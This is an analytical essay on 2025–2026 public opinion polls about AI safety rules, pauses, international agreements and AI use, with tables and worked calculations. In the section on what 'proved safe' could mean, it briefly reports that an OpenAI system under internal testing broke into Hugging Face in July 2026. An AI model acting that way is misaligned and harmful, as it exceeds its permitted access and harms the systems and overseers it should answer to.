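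A better test is to mention something people want. Bryson Gillette had people rate the benefits of "expert-level" AI, which could do the work of skilled specialists, before asking whether companies should develop it. Although 83 percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, 56 percent said that nobody should develop it, or that nobody should until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. At least 39 percent must have held both views. Respondents had also rated the risks, which would have made them less favorable to development. Politico's question also mentioned significant benefits, and somewhat more people in each country still chose the pause.

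Researchers at the University of Maryland's CISSM asked people to judge arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before deciding whether to support it. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including the claim that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74 percent ended up supporting a treaty. Evidently, people can accept that a restriction has real drawbacks and still want it. But lethal autonomous weapons are easier to oppose than a better chatbot, and respondents only had to consider the drawbacks, not bear them.

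People also don't agree to every restriction, as they might if they were answering carelessly. Most voters rejected a ban when they could have guardrails instead. Support for tests and standards held up in every comparison, so the suspicion that people agree without much thought casts less doubt on it than on support for a halt.

The other things people want are better evidence that they would give up little for AI safety. CBS News found that most Americans want AI development to slow down but also think the country must develop it faster than China. A government might be unable to do both. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues, so a politician who opposed safety standards might lose few votes over it.

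A pollster could test the objection by showing randomly chosen groups the same proposal with different drawbacks. One group might read that the rule would add 10 dollars a month to the price of AI services, another that it would delay a new cancer drug by two years, and a third would read about no drawback. Differences in support between the groups would show how much people say they would give up for the rule.

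### Who should do the testing?

People generally prefer outside experts to either companies or the government. In the nine-country survey, 76 percent of Britons agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, while 62 percent supported a government-backed safety institute doing so. Across the nine countries, support for an institute ranged from 51 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Italy. Bryson Gillette found that Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, although people who knew little about AI's abilities ranked them first.

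Voters prefer government oversight of AI when the only alternative is oversight by companies. The AI Policy Institute found that they preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. Yet 63 percent of voters told Fox News they had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Balara's May 2026 report found that 54 percent of voters gave the tech industry "a great deal" of responsibility for dealing with AI, while 51 percent gave the federal government that much.

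These results are easier to reconcile if people hold a company responsible for making its product safe but don't trust it to judge whether it has done so. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from several countries and concludes that people support regulation but trust neither companies nor governments to do it well alone. It cites an international survey from 2022 in which 70 percent wanted government and industry to regulate AI together, though 67 percent also accepted an independent AI regulator and 64 percent accepted regulation by industry. A legal requirement that governments enforce and independent experts check would probably fit all these answers best.

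### What "proved safe" could mean

The polls set conditions of very different strictness, even when the headlines sound alike:

- **Quinnipiac** proposed a stop until safety "can be evaluated". Reliable tests would be enough to end it, even if the first system to take them failed.
- **Opinium** proposed a pause until stronger safeguards are in place, which wouldn't require evidence about any particular system.
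- **Bryson Gillette** offered development only after someone confirms that AI can be controlled and made safe.
- **The AI Policy Institute** described a ban that would last until research proves that more powerful systems would be safe.

None of these conditions sets a limit on the remaining risk. Many people may be thinking of medicines, and 68 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs over light-touch oversight. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects if the benefits are large enough, and can withdraw one that turns out to be worse than expected. Someone worried about extinction might want a much stricter standard, because nobody could withdraw an AI after it had caused one. Nobody could show that an AI poses no risk, since tests can reveal dangerous abilities but can't rule out ones the testers missed.

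It also matters whether people want proof before companies build a system or only before they release it. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in internal testing, so a law requiring proof only before release would not have prevented the attack. Some people who say "before release" may assume that an unreleased system can't hurt anyone, and might ask for earlier checks if they knew about this case.

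None of these questions makes approval depend on agreement among experts. The nine-country survey asked about testing by independent experts, but a handful of testers could approve a system that many researchers considered dangerous. The 2024 survey by Palm and colleagues came closer with the statement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, but it didn't specify what should happen if scientists disagreed about whether they understood them. Broad support for testing is therefore not evidence that the public wants to wait for the scientific consensus demanded in the October 2025 statement.

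A poll could measure how much expert agreement people want before a company releases an AI system. It could ask whether the government should allow the release of a new system that has passed tests by independent experts, but that a third of AI researchers still think could cause a catastrophe. The pollster would randomly vary that share from 1 percent to half across respondents.

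## Do people want a binding international agreement on AI?

A country can require its own companies to prove that their AI is safe, but it can't stop companies elsewhere from building dangerous AI. No treaty yet limits frontier AI, so pollsters can only ask about hypothetical agreements. People in most of the countries surveyed slightly prefer international rules to national ones, though they care far more about whether the rules put safety first. The two leading AI powers are the exceptions, since Americans show no clear preference and people in China prefer national rules.

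### An experiment in seven countries

The best evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that they ran online in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

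- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against harms from AI, or to strengthen technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities, or technology firms regulating themselves.
- **Level:** rules that each country sets for itself, or rules that many countries agree on.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the international proposals were, on average, the same as the national ones in every other way. If people chose them more often, it must be because they were international.

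The proposal's purpose mattered most. Making it about safety rather than innovation raised the chance that people would choose it by 12.5 percentage points, from about 44 percent to 56 percent. Making the rules international raised that chance by only 2.9 points, from roughly 48.5 percent to 51.5 percent.

These splits make both preferences look a little weaker than they were. In about 43 percent of pairs the two proposals had the same purpose, and when both were about safety, a safety proposal was bound to win and another bound to lose. Counting only the other 57 percent, people must have chosen safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time:

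(0.5625 − 0.43 × 0.5) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation gives about 53 percent for international rules over national ones, which is still close to an even split.

People chose the first of the two proposals on the screen 55.8 percent of the time, a gap about four times as large as the one between international and national rules. This order effect doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people had no strong view. About 39 percent also failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences in the same directions.

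Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and international rules scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones. Both averaged above the midpoint, so most people would probably accept either.

The preference was strongest for AI in war, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because the harm from military AI obviously crosses borders. Extinction would affect every country, so people might favour international rules even more strongly to prevent it. But the experiment didn't cover extinction, and people who think of it as remote might not care who makes the rules.

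Fear of AI doesn't seem to make people much keener on international rules. Participants who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed far less on who should make the rules and at what level. General attitudes to international cooperation mattered more. The preference for international rules was sizeable among people who wanted their country to help solve global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, and almost absent among people who didn't. Warnings about AI could therefore increase demand for safety without much increasing support for a treaty.

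### The countries that matter most

The average across all seven countries hides large differences. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal:

| Country | International instead of national rules | Safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
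| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (not statistically significant) | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 (not statistically significant) |

A strong preference for safety evidently doesn't always come with a preference for international rules. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety but didn't mind whether the rules were national or international. Indians leaned towards international rules but had only a weak preference for safety. The Indian, South African and British figures are less certain than the others because those samples included few people with little education, so their answers were weighted heavily.

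A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are based. The seven-country average gives South Africa the same weight as each of them, so it's a poor guide to whether Americans and Chinese people would support such a treaty. With its margin of error, the American result ranges from about −0.9 to +1.7 points. That range is narrow enough to rule out a strong preference in either direction, at least for proposals worded like these, so the lack of a clear preference isn't just due to a small sample.

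Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where public opinion often reflects a country's competitive position. People in a leading country may feel they would lose their advantage under shared rules. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and Britain, Germany and India also rank among the world's top ten in AI.

Still, the results don't show that Americans or Chinese would reject an agreement. Adding the effects of the three features gives a rough prediction of how often people would choose a given combination. For safety rules written by governments, the results are:

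| Participants | If the rules are international | If the rules are national |
|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 59% | 56% |
| United States | 60% | 60% |
| China | 54% | 58% |

International safety rules written by governments score above 50 percent even in China, mainly because people there strongly prefer that governments, rather than companies, write the rules. Of the options in the experiment, these rules are the closest to a binding treaty. Support for "international" rules alone doesn't show support for a treaty, because that category also included self-regulation by companies, much like the voluntary pledges they made in Seoul in 2024. Participants also weren't told whether anyone would enforce the rules or what would happen if a major country refused to join.

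Americans seemed more in favor of international rules in an earlier poll. In a July 2023 survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 41 percent of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24 percent preferred national regulation after being given arguments for both. For military uses such as nuclear weapons, 60 percent wanted international rules. Opinion may have changed by December 2025, when Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment, but the methods could also explain the difference. Participants weighing three features at once can ignore the one that matters least to them, which voters can't do when they are asked only about the level of regulation.

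### Whom Americans trust with powerful AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a related survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. The survey asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership of several countries, and a partnership between government and business.

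The two kinds of partnership were the most popular named options, and together they drew more than half of the people who chose a named option. But the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, since one in five Americans told Bryson Gillette later that year that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

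The question is also about running AI systems, which is different from limiting them. Some researchers have proposed an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that many countries fund. A person could trust such a laboratory with the most powerful AI and still oppose a treaty that stopped American companies from building their own.

Most respondents also wanted the United States to lead. When asked to rate importance out of 10, 72 percent gave American leadership in AI a 6 or higher, and 78 percent did the same for monitoring the most capable systems, so at least half of the sample rated both highly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. That is too strong if many people chose a 6 or 7. Pew Research Center (2026) used worded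 answers instead of a number scale when it surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and only 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Another 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all.

Sargent and colleagues then used regression to see which attitudes went with which choice. For each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 percent. For each extra point of concern about China leading in AI, the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 14 percent and those of choosing private firms by about 11 percent. Concern about China had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, so it seems to make American institutions more attractive without putting people off international ones.

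### Slowing down alone or together

People who want both safety and American leadership have a good reason to prefer a joint limit to a national one. Consider a voter who fears a catastrophe but also doesn't want China to pull ahead. The table gives invented scores for how this voter might judge each outcome compared with carrying on as now:

| Outcome | Reduced danger | Delayed benefits of AI | Loss of the lead to China | Total |
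|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States slows down alone | +2 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Both countries slow down | +7 | −2 | 0 | +5 |
| Both promise to slow down, but China cheats | +2 | −2 | −5 | −5 |

This voter is worse off if the United States slows down alone, because it would lose its lead and China could still build the dangerous system. If both countries slow down, the danger falls much further and neither gains on the other. But an agreement that China breaks is no better than slowing down alone. If *q* is the chance that China keeps its promise, the agreement is worth 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 5. The voter should support it only if China is more likely than not to comply.

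Inspections could change the voter's mind because they would make cheating less likely and could reveal it early enough for the United States to catch up. That is why "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by AI company employees, asked for ways to check an agreement before asking anyone to slow down.

Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which 58 percent of British adults were sceptical that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. Yet in September 2023, 64 percent of British adults thought governments internationally were doing too little to regulate AI, and only 3 percent thought they were doing too much. Many people apparently want governments to try to work together on AI even though they doubt it will succeed.

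The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found less support for joint action than for acting alone, though joint action should be more popular if most Americans reasoned like the voter in the example. International coordination on safety standards had 55 percent support and 26 percent opposition, whereas 71 percent supported mandatory safety tests at home. Of the 15 measures that the institute compared by party, coordination had the least support among both Democrats and Republicans.

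This doesn't refute the argument for joint action, because the institute asked about working with allies, and an agreement with Britain or Japan wouldn't stop China from pulling ahead. Voters may also think that safety tests put the country at little disadvantage, in which case they have no reason to wait for other countries to adopt them.

The same poll suggests that many Americans who support cooperation on AI have friendly countries in mind. About three-quarters of people in each party wanted to keep US adversaries from getting AI, and 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls. Governments could combine such controls with a treaty, as they have done with nuclear technology, but China might well refuse to sign an agreement with a country trying to hold back its AI industry.

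### Would Americans give up the lead?

Most voters favour caution on AI even when a poll question raises competition with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, without giving China as a reason for speed. The split was almost identical, with 80 percent choosing protection and 19 percent choosing innovation.

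However, these questions don't all make caution equally costly:

| American poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Gallup | Keep safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | About 80% to 9% |
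| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the US lead to impose strict safety measures and tests | Race to get well ahead of China | 50% to 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead | Not given | A majority chose stricter rules |

Voters answering the Fox News question could assume that careful development would still keep the United States ahead. Gallup's cautious option mentions slower progress but not a rival overtaking the country. *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) describes a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which supporters of the cautious option wanted to use America's lead to prevent any single country from building an overly powerful AI, so they weren't offering to give up that lead.

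Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) has the fairest test, because its cautious option includes the risk that the country could lose its lead. Most voters still chose stricter rules. But the question presented the loss only as a possibility and didn't explain what it might mean for their jobs or for national security.

People answer differently when the alternative is Chinese leadership in AI. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, more Americans agreed than disagreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI would be a greater danger to American safety than rapid development at home. The group concludes that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, but it also found that only a minority wanted rapid development. A person can think Chinese leadership would be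 worse than rapid American development and still want to avoid both.

When people rate goals separately, they put competition with China well below safety. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to focus on keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with countries like China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans gave more weight to competition than Democrats did, so an agreement that seemed to favour China would probably lose more support on the right.

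In a CBS News poll, most Americans wanted both a slowdown in AI and faster progress than China's. A joint slowdown could satisfy both demands if the United States was ahead when it began and both countries kept to it, but a national slowdown might not. This is the best reason to think that support for an agreement with China could exceed support for acting alone, though none of these polls offered people both choices.

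### A treaty that someone enforces

A University of Maryland survey on lethal autonomous weapons comes closest to asking about a binding treaty. In summer 2025, 74 percent of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty that would ban these weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban, down from 81 percent in March 2024. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent), according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

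One argument against the treaty was that it could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons anyway. At least 60 percent found this convincing, so at least a third of the sample must have found it convincing and still supported the treaty. Some may have thought that the enforcement agency would deal with cheats. Others may have seen no harm in the United States *working towards* a treaty, since it could still refuse to sign if its rivals stayed out.

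That last possibility limits what we can infer from the result about one-sided restraint. Neither this question nor any of the other surveys here specified which countries would join. A supporter might want a ban under any circumstances, or only if China and Russia accepted it too. To separate these groups, a survey would have to randomly vary the member countries and keep the rest of the treaty the same.

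The treaty also covers only one use of AI. None of these surveys included a question about a joint pause with China or a treaty on superintelligence, so strong support for a weapons ban doesn't show that people support either.

The survey questions also don't cover whether people would wait for a treaty before using AI. They are about what governments should do or whom people trust, so someone who wants every country to sign a binding agreement could give the same answers whether they refuse to use chatbots or use one every day.

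## Do people hold off using AI until safety is agreed?

Americans have taken up AI quickly, although most say it is advancing too fast. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49 percent used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center). Those two shares add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of adults must have both used chatbots and thought AI was advancing too quickly. If chatbot use and this opinion were unrelated, the overlap would be about 31 percent.

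Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count only under the older wording, so the real growth may have been more than 16 points.

Trust has not grown along with use. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 27 percent had never used AI, down from 33 percent in April 2025, and the share who used it for research had risen from 37 to 51 percent. But only 21 percent trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always, virtually unchanged from before, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

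Estimates of use differ because pollsters count different things. Rutgers's 72 percent includes everyone who had ever used a major AI tool. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) found that 64 percent had used one in the past month and 50 percent used one weekly. These figures may still miss some contact with AI. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had.

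Many regular users of AI also worry that it could threaten humanity. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 77 percent of Americans said they were concerned about this, and 35 percent used AI at least once a week, so at least a third of those weekly users must have been concerned.

### After the warnings of September 2026

OpenAI's figures show that use grew. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, CTV News reported. It passed a billion in August and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay both came during those weeks of growth.

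On 2 December OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion" users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Growth may have slowed after September, which would fit a delayed reaction to the warnings. But the phrase could mean anything from 1.21 to 1.29 billion, so ChatGPT could also have gained another 80 million users.

A worldwide count of weekly users is also a poor way to detect caution. Nearly one in four British adults told Opinium that they had cut back. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, that would be about 13 million people, or 1 percent of its users. People who went from using it every day to once a week would still be counted.

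American polls taken around that time don't suggest a retreat either. From 1 to 5 October, 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Weekly use was higher than favourability, at 55 percent in YouGov results published on 7 October. YouGov had reported 35 percent the previous December, but that question asked about the past year, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. None of these polls asked an identically worded question about use before and after the warnings, and all of them could have missed a small drop.

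One survey did find a fall in AI use, but it came before September. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports that heavy daily use had dropped by 31 percent in a year. The most likely cause was that the novelty had worn off, since the share of people who cited opposition to AI on principle as a barrier had also fallen, to 10 percent.

### Boycotts

Some people responded to Coxon's warning by trying to use AI less. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a clip of his CNN interview and argued that everyone should limit their use. A few agreed, but others thought she was "the weird friend", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*.

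The day after Coxon's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) says people could end it once the leading companies "get their house in order", meaning that they can build AI that reliably follows instructions. Of the prominent appeals that autumn, his came closest to asking people to hold off until AI is safe. Yet Marcus doesn't expect extinction, because he thinks humans are too resilient and widely spread for AI to kill them all. He fears catastrophes such as engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. He named no test for when the companies had done enough, and there is no sign in the usage figures that many people joined him.

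A boycott of ChatGPT earlier in the year had a measurable effect, but it was over a military agreement rather than a lack of agreed safety commitments. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems. *Is it finally time to boycott ChatGPT?* (Waite, 2026) reports that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295 percent on 28 February. The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed more than 1.2 million participants, or about one for every 750 weekly ChatGPT users.

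Many of those who left ChatGPT seem to have gone to a competitor. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic gained users and that its chatbot Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store. In a slower shift between February and July, the share of American AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points while Google's Gemini gained 6.8, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. Switching makes sense as a protest against one company's military contract, but it doesn't reduce extinction risk if the other company is building equally powerful systems.

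### Why some people don't use AI

Pew and Verasight have both asked Americans who don't use AI why they don't. Pew had non-users rate five possible reasons one at a time (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Verasight asked for people's main reasons twice, first in summer 2025 for its *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, and again from 22 December to 6 January.

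| Reason for not using AI | Pew, February 2026 (major reason) | Verasight, winter 2025–26 | Verasight, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest, need or use for it | 60% | 48% | 53% |
| Concern about privacy | 54% | 26% | 30% |
| Distrust (in Pew's survey, of its accuracy) | 45% | 37% | 38% |
| Concern about its impact on society | Not offered | 29% | 27% |
| Not knowing how to use it | 29% | 17% | 24% |
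| Cost | Not offered | 3% | 5% |

Neither pollster appears to have offered extinction, missing regulation or a lack of expert agreement as a reason, so the number of Americans who abstain on those grounds can only be guessed roughly. A person who abstains because of extinction risk would probably choose "impact on society". In Verasight's winter survey, 22 percent of adults never used AI and another 15 percent used it less than once a month. The 29 percent who cited society were between 6 and 11 percent of all adults, depending on whether both groups answered the question or only those who never used AI. Many of them will have meant jobs, creativity or schools. A few people who fear extinction may also have chosen "distrust", but few can have given a reason that wasn't listed, since only 3 percent of non-users in the summer survey did so.

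Pew's results suggest a similar upper limit. Someone who is only waiting for AI to be proved safe would presumably be interested in using it. But 83 percent of non-users said a lack of interest was at least a minor reason for not using it, and the remaining 17 percent were about 9 percent of adults. That estimate could be somewhat low, because some people may have lost interest because they think AI is dangerous. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40 percent who said they were not at all likely to.

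In YouGov's October results, covered in Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It*, 55 percent of people with at least one concern about using AI used it weekly, compared with 61 percent of people with none. This small gap does not show that opinions about AI have no bearing on use. It is small partly because 89 percent of Americans had at least one concern, and that group includes everyone from the mildly wary to the terrified.

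A different question in the same survey separates people much better. Among weekly users, 52 percent thought AI's impact on society had been positive and 22 percent thought it had been negative. Among people who never used AI, 6 percent thought it positive and 75 percent negative. From these and the overall figures one can work out how many people in each camp used AI weekly:

- **AI's impact is positive:** 0.55 × 0.52 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 82 percent
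- **AI's impact is negative:** 0.55 × 0.22 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 31 percent

People who think AI is bad for society are much less likely to use it, though nearly a third of them use it every week. YouGov's Rishad Dsouza cautions that the data can't show whether the use or the opinion came first. Other surveys of AI users have the same limitation. Either could have come first without anyone waiting for a safety agreement.

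### Use that people didn't choose

Many workers are required to use AI, so their use shows very little about what they believe. Rutgers found that 44 percent of employed Americans used AI for work in summer 2026, up from 32 percent in late 2024, and 31 percent of all employed adults said their job required it. If everyone whose job required AI did use it, they made up about 70 percent of the people who used it at work.

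Workers who have a choice often decline to use AI. AllMind's *As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to* summarises a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employed adults, in which roughly half used AI at work once a year or never. Of the non-users, 46 percent preferred to work without it, and about four in ten cited ethics, privacy or doubts about its usefulness. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) indicates that the share of people who never used AI professionally fell from 58 to 45 percent between April and November 2025.

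### What people say would make them readier to use AI

People often say that safeguards would make them trust AI more. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring of its reliability or independent checks. In the United States, many people told the non-profit Fathom that rules would make AI more trustworthy, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025).

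Greater trust in AI doesn't necessarily lead to greater use. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66 percent of respondents already used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it without being willing to trust it. A safeguard might make these people more comfortable with AI without changing how much they use it.

Experiments with labels come a little closer to measuring behaviour, though they still record only whether people say they would use an imaginary product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that auditors had approved them. The label raised people's trust and their willingness to use the system, particularly when the stakes were high. A German team led by Magdalena Wischnewski found that seals did not raise trust in general,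 but did among people who trusted the body that issued them. Needing a trusted issuer could be a serious obstacle in the United States, where Fathom found that only 42 percent had confidence in federal agencies to ensure proper guardrails, the lowest figure for any institution it asked about.

Pew's surveys offer a crude check on whether people hold off using AI until they can rely on regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent, yet chatbot use grew by about half. If many people had been holding off, chatbot use should have stalled.

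People seem to set conditions on *how* they use AI. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 68 percent would not let an AI act without specific approval. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan or parole. OpenAI seems to have designed its new agents, called dots, for this reluctance. A dot can browse websites and sign in to a person's accounts with permission, but the user must confirm every payment. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes but refuses to give it a credit card is holding off on some uses until they trust it more, yet every survey described here counts that person as a user.

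### Why using AI doesn't prove that people disbelieve the warnings

People can coherently use AI while wanting it eliminated, so use alone doesn't show that their poll answers were insincere. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company that lets people sell their personal data to AI developers, argued in the case of data centres that people who call themselves anti-AI are "using it", and doubted that they would accept losing ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* collected a few anonymous replies from Reddit, a discussion site. One commenter regularly used large language models but would still choose to eliminate them if given the power.

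Suppose that using AI is worth *b* to a person. By abstaining, she gives up *b* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a tiny amount *d*. If the catastrophe would cost her *L*, abstaining pays only if

*d* × *L* > *b*.

This condition does not depend on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent has the same reason to keep using ChatGPT as someone who puts it at 1 percent, if neither can change that chance.

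A hypothetical user would lose 200 dollars' worth of help by giving up ChatGPT for a year. She values her life at 10 million dollars, roughly the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules. A generous assumption is that the risk of extinction would fall from 10 to 5 percent if all 1.2 billion weekly users quit, with each contributing equally. Her quitting would then lower the risk by 0.05 ÷ 1.2 billion, or about 1 in 24 billion.

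| Who gives up ChatGPT | Fall in the risk | Worth to her | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She alone | 1 in 24 billion | 0.04 cents | $200 |
| All 1.2 billion users | 5 percentage points | $500,000 | $200 |

Quitting alone would be worthwhile for her only if it lowered the risk by at least 1 in 50,000, which is about 480,000 times her share. But she would gladly quit if everyone else did, so she has good reason to vote for a law that makes everyone stop and to keep using ChatGPT until it passes. The AI companies say they face the same dilemma.

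The calculation assumes that she cares only about herself. If she valued every life on Earth as much as her own, the loss would be 8 billion times larger, and her share of the reduction would be worth about 3.3 million dollars. On these numbers she should quit, and that would hold even if she valued a stranger's life only 1/17,000 as much as her own. Self-interest can explain why people who fear extinction keep using AI, but it doesn't show that they should.

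For an unselfish person, the answer depends on *d*, which is the hardest number to estimate. Cancelling one account will almost certainly change nothing, but there is a tiny chance that it changes a decision, such as whether to build another data centre. *d* could be far below an equal share if investors replaced the lost income or if another country built the same systems anyway. She might also do more good by using AI and donating some of what she gains to a group that campaigns for binding rules.

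The same condition helps explain the reasons people give for not using AI. Someone who never uses a chatbot removes the whole risk that it will misuse what she types or give her wrong answers, so *d* is large for both worries. Non-users in Pew's survey cited these two most, after a lack of interest. The 29 percent in Verasight's survey who cited the impact on society gain almost nothing for themselves by abstaining. They presumably do it because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong.

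### Today's chatbots and tomorrow's systems

Someone could also use ChatGPT with a clear conscience because the warnings are mostly about future systems. Even the October 2025 statement calls for a stop to developing superintelligence, not to using existing chatbots, so a person who fully agrees with it doesn't need to stop using them.

People also judge AI's effects on themselves separately from its effects on society. The Pulse of NH reported that in an ABC News poll from October 2026, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Because those figures add up to 107 percent, at least 7 percent must have given both answers.

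The objection to this view is that using AI today helps fund future systems. OpenAI earns about 10 billion dollars a quarter, according to its chief financial officer, and more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, Mediasat reports. If each of them paid 20 dollars a month for the Plus plan, they would bring in 24 billion dollars a year, or about 60 percent of the company's income at its current quarterly rate. The real share will differ because OpenAI also sells other plans. Together, subscribers help fund the research that the experts warn about, and if most of them left, OpenAI would have to raise the money elsewhere or spend less.

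The objection applies less to the other 1.1 billion users, who pay nothing and cost OpenAI money to serve. They still help it indirectly, because a large audience attracts investors and advertisers. Anthropic took in 17 billion dollars in a quarter from about 40 million customers, far more per customer than OpenAI. A boycott by individuals might have little effect on a company whose income depends on other businesses. A person who wants to avoid funding frontier AI could cancel a subscription and keep using the free version. One subscription is about a 170-millionth of OpenAI's yearly income, so here too one person acting alone would have little effect.

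### Genetically modified food in Europe

In the late 1990s many Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food, although most experts said the approved products were safe. The European Commission's *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010) drew on the work of more than 500 independent research groups and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. By then GM ingredients had been almost absent from European supermarkets for about ten years. The reverse has happened with AI, which the public uses even though prominent experts warn of disaster.

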